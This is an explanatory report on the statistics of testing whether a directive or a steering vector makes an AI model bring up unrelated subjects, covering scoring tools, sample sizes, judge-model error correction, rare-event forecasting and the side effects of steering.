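| Health | 20% | 18% | −2 | −0.13 |
| Travel | 14% | 13% | −1 | −0.09 |
| Money | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Heating | 1% | 8% | +7 | +2.15 |

Heating's share is eight times what it was, but heating still ranks last. The order of the subjects hasn't changed, so the rank correlation is 1 and doesn't reveal the increase. An ordinary correlation, which uses the shares themselves, isn't much better at revealing it. It is 0.97, about the same as the famous Chapel Hill figure.

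The difference in shares is the easiest replacement to understand. Here it means that seven more paragraphs in every hundred are about heating when the directive is added. But the small falls in the other rows are partly arithmetic. As Benoit and Laver explain, shares that add up to 100% can't move independently, so a gain for one subject has to come from the others. If the tester removes the heating paragraphs and recalculates, food's share of the rest is almost unchanged, at 30.3% without the directive and 30.4% with it. Mention rates avoid this problem because one answer can mention any number of subjects.

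The log odds are better for comparing changes in rare and common subjects. If p is a subject's share or mention rate, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the change is

change in log odds = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

where p₁ is the rate with the directive and p₀ the rate without it. A seven-point rise from 1% to 8% gives 2.15, while a seven-point rise from 40% to 47% gives only about 0.29. If the baseline has no mentions at all, the formula breaks down, and the usual fix is to add half a mention and half a non-mention to each side.

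Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, used log odds to find out which climate solutions language models bring up more or less often after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They gave 64 versions of a question about climate solutions to 29 models, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. Their statistical model allowed for the fact that some questions and model families favour certain topics anyway. With one assistant, a version for directives would be

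log odds of a mention = baseline + effect of the directive + effect of the question

In the larger post-trained models, the log odds of mentioning renewable energy rose by 3.8, while those for alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches fell. Peter and colleagues describe the rise as making renewable energy about 44.7 times more likely to appear, but 44.7 is the ratio of the odds. Multiplying the odds by 44.7 takes a topic from 1% to 31%, or from 40% to 97%, which is less than two and a half times as often. A release report should therefore give both mention rates beside any change in log odds.

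### Choosing a scoring tool

All of these calculations depend on something or someone deciding what each answer is about. The main options fail in different ways:

| Tool | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Counting named subjects cheaply and repeatably | Misses paraphrases and counts innocent uses |
| Embedding similarity | Detecting a drift in meaning without the expected words | Unreliable for single answers |
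| Topic classifier | Comparing many subjects at once | Can overlook asides and subjects outside its categories |
| Judge model | Recognising paraphrases, context and tone | Can make the same mistake every time |
| Human coders | Deciding difficult cases and checking the other tools | Slow, and inconsistent without training |

When Gonen and colleagues used embedding scores to calculate the Leak-Rate, the scores were fairly good for averages but poor for single answers. An overall embedding score also doesn't show which subject has changed. When Peter and colleagues asked about poverty and homelessness, the average distance in meaning between the keywords in the answers fell from 0.71 to 0.59 after post-training, so the answers had become more alike. Only the topic counts showed that universal basic income and retraining had gained attention while reforms of landlordship and pensions had lost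 it.

Their topic classifier was right 89% of the time on a balanced test set. That is adequate for common topics but could be a serious problem for rare ones. If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of off-topic answers as about heat pumps, it adds about 10 false mentions per 1,000 answers, compared with 4 real ones in the baseline of the earlier example. Subtracting the baseline removes these errors on average if they are equally common with and without the directive, but the noise they add remains. Correcting for scoring errors is part of working out how many answers the test needs.

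A judge model is probably the best single tool for a directive, because it can distinguish a heat pump from a bicycle pump and recognise "a subsidy for greener heating" as the grant. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether an answer included an argument, a narrow question for which they gave it explicit criteria. Its chance-corrected agreement with two human raters was 0.90 and 0.89, compared with 0.85 between the raters themselves. "Does this answer mention a grant, subsidy or other public money for heating?" is a similar question, but "Is this answer too keen on electric heating?" is much harder to judge.

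A judge model can give the same scores twice and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes this point about two locally run judge models. Nine people rated the same 300 answers and agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so disagreement among them couldn't explain much of the gap between their ratings and the judges' ratings.

Another check comes from Benoit and Laver, who added planetary defence (protection from asteroids and comets) to the list of issues as a control, because they expected no party manifesto to mention it. The household assistant's judge could look for beekeeping in the same way, after the tester has removed any questions about bees. If the judge reports beekeeping in 1% of answers, a similar figure for heat pumps is little evidence that the answers discuss heat pumps.

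The word list and the judge work well together. The tester can run both on every answer, then have people review the answers where the two results differ, plus a random sample of those that neither flagged. The random sample is needed to find leaks that both tools miss.

### Checking that scorers agree

Plain percentage agreement is almost useless for rare mentions. Suppose two coders read 1,000 answers and each finds 10 that mention heat pumps, but only 5 answers are on both lists. They agree on 99% of the answers because nearly all of them don't mention heat pumps, yet each coder missed half of what the other found.

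Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure in this kind of research, corrects for such easy agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the coders disagree on 1.0% of answers, and chance would produce disagreement on about 2.0%, so alpha is about 0.50. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), a test of 46 language models against human experts, applies the usual thresholds, which treat alpha as reliable at 0.80 or more, tentative from 0.67 to 0.79, and unreliable below that.

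Alpha is unstable when the sample is small. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns that with 100 texts, changing one label can shift it sharply. In an extreme case, two coders read 100 answers and both find the only mention of a heat pump, so alpha is 1. If one of them misses it, alpha falls to 0. A check on a random sample of off-topic answers would have this problem, so the sample should include plenty of answers that the word list or judge has flagged.

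Training also matters. Agreement between the human coders in that study varied widely and sometimes fell below the usual thresholds, but they had no training, practice round or discussion of disagreements. For the heat-pump test, two coders could score 50 practice answers, discuss their differences, rewrite the rules and then score a fresh set separately. Information about which answers came from the version with the directive should be hidden from the coders and left out of the judge model's input, because someone who expects to find heat pumps is more likely to count a vague remark about a cosy kitchen as a mention.

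The tester should then compare the judge's scores with the human coders' scores, separately for answers with and without the directive. A judge that misses a fifth of mentions in both sets will underestimate the leak by a fifth. If it misses a larger share in one set than the other, its scores can show a leak where there is none or hide a real one.

### Searching for differences nobody listed

Scoring with a fixed list can only find what is on the list. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to search for unexpected differences between two models. Both need only the models' answers, so they could also compare one model with and without a directive.

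In one method, a language model reads a pair of answers to each of 1,000 WildChat prompts and describes how the two differ. Software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". The other method, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), passes all the answers through a separate language model. A sparse autoencoder breaks that model's activations into many simpler features, and the method identifies which features are active more often for one set of answers.

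Kempf and colleagues checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, where a judge model decided which answer in each pair fitted the description better, if either did. They calculated two numbers:

- frequency = pairs where the difference appears / all pairs
- accuracy = pairs where it appears in the predicted direction / pairs where it appears

A false hypothesis should have an accuracy of around 50%. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. This is encouraging for leakage tests, where the effects may be about as rare. In the same comparison, the trained model's answers averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original, but only the method based on descriptions detected this difference.

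The search also found undocumented changes in a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A simple count confirmed one of them, an increase in tables from 0.7% of answers in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview. Using a search to suggest a difference and a cruder method to measure it is a good way to combine the tools.

Both methods failed to detect that a model had been trained to assume its user was a woman. They found only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Few of the WildChat prompts could reveal the assumption, and the model never stated it. Similarly, a search of soup recipes could miss a bias against gas that appears only in answers to questions about cookers.

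Before trusting such a search, the tester can run it on the baseline and the repeated baseline. The number of differences it finds there is a rough estimate of how many false discoveries to expect from the real comparison.

### Whether a chatbot's emphasis reaches users

The measures so far cover only the text. There is little evidence on whether extra mentions of heat pumps would make users think heat pumps are more important. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan left the effects on users to future work.

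Geiß (2026) compared chatbots' answers about the 2025 Norwegian election with search results and news coverage. When asked ordinary questions, the chatbots stressed much the same issues and candidates as search engines and news sites, but divided their attention more evenly among the major parties than the news media did. When the query included personal details, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots stressed a different set of issues and parties. A leakage test therefore needs the same personal details in every condition, and some of its conversations should include them if the product stores facts about users. Geiß also surveyed a small number of voters and concluded that chatbots had little impact at the time, since few people asked them about the election and most who did asked ordinary questions.

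*Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025), a Dutch survey of 352 people, looked more directly for effects on users. Every day for a week in October 2021, people who got news mainly from Google Assistant, Facebook or the public broadcaster NOS listed the most important issues in the country and in the news. The researchers expected Google Assistant users to have more varied priorities than NOS readers but less varied ones than Facebook users. They also expected a news source to have more influence on people who trusted it and paid attention to it. The results did not support these hypotheses. Instead, Google Assistant users seemed to agree least with other people about what mattered.

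This isn't strong evidence that chatbots have no effect on users' agendas. Google Assistant was then a voice assistant, not a chatbot built on a large language model. The researchers compared users' lists with one another, not with what each source had told them. People had chosen their own news sources, so the differences between the groups may have existed before they used them.

Research on writing assistants provides better evidence. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from a GPT-3 assistant that the experimenters had made either positive or critical about social media. The topics in the suggestions strongly predicted the topics in the essays, even when the analysis left out text that writers had accepted directly. In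 separate interviews, writers said they felt in control. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

Some of that link could come from people influencing the assistant, since it generated its suggestions from what they had already written. It was also an old model with a deliberate slant, and its suggestions concerned the subject of the essay. A stray line about grants under a soup recipe is much easier to ignore than a sentence that appears at the cursor while someone is deciding what to write.

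Other experiments show that chatbots can affect what people know and whom they support. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates that up to 13% of eligible British voters may have used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. In its trials, researching political issues with a chatbot increased people's knowledge as much as searching the web. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In both cases people were discussing politics with the chatbot, and in the second it was trying to persuade them. These experiments therefore don't show what happens when a chatbot keeps bringing up something the user didn't ask about.

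Users would also get much less exposure than the viewers in Iyengar and colleagues' New Haven experiment, who saw 15 to 21 minutes of stories about one problem over four days. At the invented everyday leakage rate of 0.42%, someone who has ten off-topic conversations a week with the household assistant would see an unwanted mention of the grant about twice a year. To test whether even frequent mentions matter, a company could adapt the experiment by randomly giving volunteers an assistant with or without the leak for several weeks, and asking them before and after which home improvements they consider most important.

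## Working out how many answers are needed

A test with 1,000 answers per condition can easily detect a leak of 2.7 percentage points but will usually miss one of 0.1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the basic calculations. Miller treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, so the mention rate in the test is only an estimate of the rate in the pool. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate:

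standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the mention rate and n is the number of answers. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. All the heat-pump numbers below are invented. If 31 of 1,000 answers mention heat pumps, the standard error is 0.55 points and the interval runs from 2.0% to 4.2%. If 4 of 1,000 baseline answers mention them, the baseline's standard error is 0.20 points. The leakage is the difference between the two rates, 2.7 points. Its standard error is √(0.55² + 0.20²), or 0.58 points, so its interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.8 points.

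### When no answer mentions the subject

The formula fails if there are no mentions at all, because the standard error is then zero, as if the tester knew for certain that the directive never leaks. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result very unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent answers all avoid the subject is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives a formula known as the rule of three:

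95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

With no mentions in 1,000 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 mentions in ten million conversations. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers without a mention. A single mention among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. Leakage can't exceed the mention rate, so these bounds also apply to leakage.

By the same rule, 400 questions are too few for the far group, the conversations least related to heating. Even with no mentions, the upper bound for that group is 0.75%. If the group makes up 70% of traffic, it could add as much as 0.53 percentage points to the everyday rate.

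Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it. Thoroughness matters for leaks too, because the bound doubles if the scoring tool finds only half of all mentions.

### Detecting a rise

To compare two conditions, a tester needs more answers when the rates are noisier and far more when the difference is smaller:

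n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the baseline rate, p₁ is the rate with the directive, and n is the number of answers in each condition. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%:

n = 7.85 × 0.005974 / 0.000016 ≈ 2,930

A placebo condition needs another 2,930 answers. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 per condition.

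In Miller's worked example, 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. This is sensible for tests of ability, where the differences that matter are often a few points, but it is a poor guide for measuring leaks, which can matter at a tenth of that size.

### Repeated answers and similar questions

Generating five answers to each of 1,000 conversations is easier than finding 5,000 conversations, but it provides less information. If a question about a cold radiator triggers a grant mention once, it will probably do so again. The intracluster correlation, r, measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers to the same conversation are no more alike than answers to different ones, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m answers per conversation, the tester divides the total number of answers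 by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With five answers per conversation and r = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 5,000 answers are worth about 1,667 independent ones. If none of them mentions heat pumps, the upper bound is roughly 3/1,667, or 0.18%, rather than the 0.06% that 5,000 independent answers would give. Generating more answers for these 1,000 conversations doesn't help much, because the total can never be worth more than 1,000/0.5, or 2,000, independent ones. Epidemiologists use the same formula for animals in herds, as Stevenson (2021) explains in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*.

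The value of r has to come from a small pilot test. In education research, where the clusters are groups of students, most values lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. For leakage, r is about 0.23 when calculated from Llama 4 Maverick's PersistBench failure rates (32% per answer and 59% per question) using the beta-binomial, a common statistical model for clustered results. PersistBench leaks were common, but a rare leak could be concentrated in a few conversations, so 0.5 is a reasonable cautious assumption.

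Similar questions cause the same problem as repeated answers. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, so the test is only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Likewise, twenty variations on one landlord letter provide much less information than twenty separate near misses.

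Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose every soup recipe has a 3% chance of mentioning the grant. At temperature 0, the model might never mention it, so the test would miss a leak that still occurs in the product.

### Comparing the same conversations

Every condition uses the same conversations, so the tester can compare them in pairs. Conversations that mention heat pumps in both conditions, or in neither, don't help to show whether the directive made a difference. Suppose that 12 conversations leak only with the directive and 2 only without it. If the directive had no effect, each of these 14 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like coin tosses. McNemar's exact test calculates the chance of a split at least this uneven:

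p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1 or 2 heads in 14 tosses, and the 2 in front allows for an uneven split in either direction.

Pairing can change the conclusion. Suppose another 20 of the 1,000 conversations mention heat pumps in both conditions, perhaps because users asked about energy. The totals are then 32 and 22, and a test that ignores the pairing gives p of about 0.17. Pairing helps much less when the baseline is close to zero. With 31 mentions against 4, pairing can narrow the interval by at most about 12%.

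The exact test is rather too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked it in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. Its false alarm rate was meant to be at most 5% but averaged only 2.0%, which means it also misses real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts from p the probability of the exact split observed. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In the heat-pump example, p becomes 0.013 − 0.0056, or about 0.007.

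In one of their medical examples, the exact test gave a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p version gave 0.039, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The tester should therefore choose the version before seeing any results. Both versions need one answer per conversation in each condition. If a conversation has several answers per condition, the tester can average them within each condition and apply Miller's standard error to the differences between the paired averages.

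### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model can make a rare leak look several times more common than it is. Its sensitivity is the share of real mentions it finds, and its specificity is the share of clean answers it correctly passes. Suppose that 0.2% of answers really mention heat pumps, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 10,000 answers, it finds 18 of the 20 real mentions but also flags about 100 clean answers:

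reported rate = 0.002 × 0.90 + 0.998 × 0.01 = 1.18%

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from epidemiology that reverses this calculation:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.01178 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, which recovers the 0.2%.

The correction is fragile because it subtracts one small number from another. If the tester estimates the specificity at 99.2%, the corrected rate is 0.42%, and at 98.8% it is slightly below zero. Errors of that size are likely because the tester has to estimate specificity from human-labelled answers, and with 1,000 clean answers the standard error is 0.31 percentage points. Narrowing the 95% interval to ±0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 labels.

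Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval, and they identify conditions in which human labels alone are more precise. Rare leaks can easily meet those conditions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels. Its tuned version is

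estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate in the other answers − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

where λ is larger when the judge's scores track the human ones more closely. Applying the two papers' variance formulas to the heat-pump example gives these standard errors, with 10,000 judged answers wherever the method uses the judge:

| Method | Answers people read | Standard error |
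|---|---|---|
| Ignore the judge | 1,000 | 0.14 points |
| Use the correction formula | 1,000 | 0.38 points |
| Use tuned prediction-powered inference | 1,000 | 0.13 points |
| Check only the answers the judge flags | About 118 | 0.05 points |

The correction formula does worse than ignoring the judge. Checking the flagged answers works best because it removes the false positives instead of estimating how many there are. The tester then divides the 18 confirmed mentions by the sensitivity to get 20. The last standard error assumes that the sensitivity is 90%, but an error in that figure has a limited effect. If it were 80%, the estimate would be 0.18% instead of 0.2%.

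Subtracting the baseline doesn't fully cancel the false positives if the directive makes them more common. If the judge's specificity is 99.3% without the directive and 99.0% with it, the subtraction leaves a false leak of 0.3 points. That could happen if the directive led the assistant to give more money-saving tips and the judge mistook some for grants. People should therefore check flagged answers from both conditions.

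Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can reverse their ranking. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. After the shared correction, Gemma appeared 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) for each model compared. The judges in this case had J values between 0.09 and 0.53. A high J isn't enough when the leak is rare. The heat-pump judge has a J of 0.89, but its false positives still outnumber the real mentions by five to one.

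### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

With 1,000 answers per condition, a test has about a 37% chance of detecting a rise in the leak rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. A company that released every directive that showed no statistically significant leak would therefore approve most directives that leak this much. It would also have an incentive to run small tests, since they rarely detect leaks.

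A better method is to decide before the test how much leakage is acceptable, and pass the directive only if the upper bound is below that limit. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. The bound is

95% upper bound = leakage + 1.645 × standard error

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only the upper end matters. Suppose the limit is 0.3 points, and the mention rate is 0.2% with the directive and 0.1% without it:

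| Answers per condition | Mentions with and without | Significant rise? | Upper bound | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 and 1 | No | 0.38 points | No |
| 3,000 | 6 and 3 | No | 0.26 points | Yes |
| 30,000 | 60 and 30 | Yes | 0.15 points | Yes |

The smallest test fails because it can't rule out a leak above the limit. The largest test shows that the leak is real but small enough to accept. These bounds are rough when there are only a few mentions, so a real test should use an exact method for the first two rows.

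The number of answers needed for a good chance of passing depends on the gap between the limit and the leakage the tester expects:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (limit − expected leakage)²

With a baseline of 0.1%, an expected leakage of 0.1 percentage points and a limit of 0.3 percentage points, an 80% chance of passing requires about 4,630 answers per condition. If the directive doesn't leak at all, about 1,370 per condition are enough.

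A bound on the raw rate may not be enough if some cases would occur anyway. According to *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, finding no liver problems among 1,250 patients would have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 such cases in that population regardless of the drug, so they added comparison groups and a non-inferiority limit. A heat-pump test also needs a baseline, because the behavior being counted may appear without the added instruction.

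### Testing many subjects at once

The list of expected leaks for the heat-pump directive has ten entries. If the tester checks each at the 5% level and the directive has no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, assuming the entries are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of entries, so each entry needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. The paired result above (p = 0.013) would no longer count as significant, and neither would its mid-p version.

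At the stricter level, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% takes about 4,970 answers per condition instead of 2,930. For entries with no mentions, the rule of three becomes a rule of 5.3, so finding no mentions in 1,000 answers gives an upper bound of 0.53%. In general, the bound is −ln(α)/n, where α is the significance level and n is the number of answers. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this kind of flexibility for early drug trials with no adverse events.

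The tester can avoid most of the extra answers by naming one main outcome in advance, such as any mention of heat pumps or the grant, and testing it at the full 5% significance level. The tester can then treat the other outcomes as leads to check in fresh conversations.

If the directive passes only when every entry is below its own pass limit, each bound can stay at 95%, because an unacceptable leak in any one entry is enough to fail the directive. But a harmless directive then has ten chances to fail, so the tests need more answers to keep its overall chance of passing high.

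### Forecasting rare leaks

An average rate says little about the worst conversation. A leak of 0.1% might be spread thinly over all conversations, or it might happen nearly every time someone asks one particular question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for predicting the worst case among many more conversations than the developer can test. For leaks, it would work like this:

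1. For each test conversation, measure the probability that an answer mentions the subject.
2. Take the ten conversations with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve to how the highest probability grows with the number of conversations, and extend it to the number expected after release.

The curve has the form

−ln Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

where Q(n) is the probability that only 1 in n conversations reaches, and c and k come from the fit. In other words, −ln Q shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that 1 in 100 conversations has at least a 1% chance of a grant mention, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 5% chance. The values of −ln Q are 4.6 and 3.0, a factor of 0.65. Multiplying by 0.65 twice more gives a chance of about 14% for the worst conversation in 10,000 and 28% for the worst in 100,000.

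Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The figure was 72% across a wider range of test sizes, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method depends heavily on which ten queries rank highest, and it assumes users ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test.

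Measuring the probabilities is also expensive. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided the cost by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, but a grant mention can take many forms and appear anywhere in an answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to measure such probabilities. They steer a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then reduce the weight of each answer according to how much more likely the steering made it:

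estimated rate = average of (probability under the original model / probability under the steered copy) × (1 if the answer misbehaves, otherwise 0)

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from a steered household assistant mention the grant, and each is 200 times more likely from the steered copy than from the original. Each then counts as 1/200 of an answer, so the estimated rate for the original is 0.5/500, or 0.1%. In the experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Rewording a query could change the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one query is a poor guide to the rates for similar ones. The method requires access to the model's weights. The experiments covered harmful answers, flattery and made-up facts in small open models, but not leaked subjects.

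*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points to a broader set of methods from statistical physics and chemistry. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories.

Methods for still rarer events aren't ready for products. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in models with one to four layers. Some earlier methods searched for inputs that trigger the event, found none and returned an estimate of zero. Which of the other methods did best depended on how heavily overestimates were penalized relative to underestimates. Developers measuring a leak would also need to decide how bad each error is. Overestimating how often an assistant mentions a grant might lead to an unnecessary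 rewrite, while underestimating how often it repeats a conspiracy theory could be much worse.

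## Testing changes made by steering

Steering needs the same kind of test as a directive, but it is more likely to leak, because a steering vector (the list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's activations) has no condition like the directive's "when users ask about home heating". Unless the developer adds one, the vector affects answers about soup as much as answers about boilers. The amount of leakage also depends on the steering strength.

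### How steering works

A language model has separate activations for every token at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, describe the usual method as three steps. For an invented attempt to steer the household assistant towards heat pumps, they would look like this:

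1. Collect answers that recommend a heat pump and similar answers that recommend something else. Run the model on both sets, average the activations in each, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector, v.
2. Choose one or more layers and a strength, α. Whenever the model processes a token, add the vector to the token's activations, h, at those layers: h′ = h + αv.
3. Let the model finish the answer from the altered activations.

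Suppose each token has three activations instead of 4,096, and that they average (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) in the heat-pump answers and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) in the others. The vector is the difference, (0.5, 0, 0.4). At a strength of 2, a token in a soup recipe with activations (0.1, 0.8, 0.3) becomes (1.1, 0.8, 1.1). A token in a question about radiators gets the same addition, because the formula doesn't depend on the conversation's topic.

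The contrasting texts have to match closely, or the vector will capture differences other than the intended subject. If all the heat-pump answers sound like sales pitches and the others don't, the vector will probably make the assistant pushier as well. To isolate refusal, Lee and colleagues attached typical refusals and typical agreements to the same 100 instructions. They then used a statistical method that finds the main direction of difference, instead of subtracting averages.

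Vectors can also come from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations. This method doesn't require contrasting texts, but someone has to work out what each feature represents, usually from the passages that activate it most. The developer then strengthens the chosen feature.

Some methods add the vector at one layer and others at several, and some add it only to the tokens after the user's message. These choices affect how well steering works, but none of them limits steering to particular subjects.

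### Golden Gate Claude

The clearest example of a steered subject appearing in unrelated answers is a May 2024 demonstration by Anthropic. The company had found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. It strengthened that feature and put the modified model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, most answers then mentioned the bridge, even when it wasn't directly relevant. When asked for a love story, the model wrote about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it typically described the bridge. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

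Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That may be a fair description of what changed inside the model, but the effect on conversations was far from precise. The demonstration was meant to show leakage, and Anthropic gave no mention rates, so we can't tell from it how much leakage a weaker change would have caused.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) was more systematic. It tested 29 features of the same model, mostly related to social bias and politics, and varied the strength of each from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, scores on two knowledge tests held up fairly well between −5 and 5, which the researchers called the "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range.

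Even within that range, features affected things that seemed largely unrelated to them. Moving a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased a measure of gender bias by 10% and a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased it by only 3.9%. The passages that activate a feature therefore don't reliably predict what strengthening it will do. The researchers steered the model while it was reading the question as well as while it was answering, so some effects may have come from misreading.

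Knowledge tests can also miss an obvious leak. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus et al. (2024) asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered six endings, some with "she" and some with "he". At a strength of 5, the edge of the sweet spot, test scores had barely changed, but the model gave one ending and then a short lecture on women in nursing. At 12, it talked about men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

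Prompts about one subject also changed the model's answers on another. When a prompt told the model that it generally supported abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time, compared with 51.5% when the prompt said it generally opposed abortion. The model may just have been guessing what else a person with that view believes. However, a prompt strongly in favour of abortion rights gave 40.9%, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. Anthropic's researchers concluded from these limited experiments that prompting and steering had comparable side effects.

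Claude 3 Sonnet is long out of date. Later studies have measured side effects more thoroughly, but mostly in open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, since steering requires access to a model's activations.

### Side effects on other behaviours

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), first released as SteeringControl, is the broadest of these studies. It applied five steering methods to three models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each experiment had one of three targets: making the model answer harmful requests, reducing invented facts (hallucination), or reducing social bias. It then measured side effects using the remaining parts of a set of 17 tests, which cover the three targets as well as reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgment, and social behaviours such as flattery.

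They summarise the side effects in a number called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over the tests of other behaviours)

If four such scores change by 0, 0, 0 and 20 points, entanglement is √(400/4), or 10. If all four change by 5 points, the total change is the same, but entanglement is 5. Squaring gives one large side effect more weight than several small ones. It also counts improvements as much as harms, which is sensible for a measure of how far a change spreads.

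Social behaviours and moral and political judgment changed most, whatever the steering targeted. The worst deterioration in a social behaviour was 76%. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement always below 2%, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects. The direction of the side effects was hard to predict. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

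Siu and colleagues also divided each method's improvement on its target by its entanglement. The best ratio for harmful requests was 9.4, while for hallucination no method got above 1.7. Some ratios were negative. Since entanglement can't be negative, steering must have moved the target the wrong way in those cases, though the researchers interpret them as side effects outweighing the benefit.

By default, they rejected steering vectors that noticeably changed the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled. A similar filter would take little compute, so it could serve as a first check on a heat-pump vector before anyone generates full answers.

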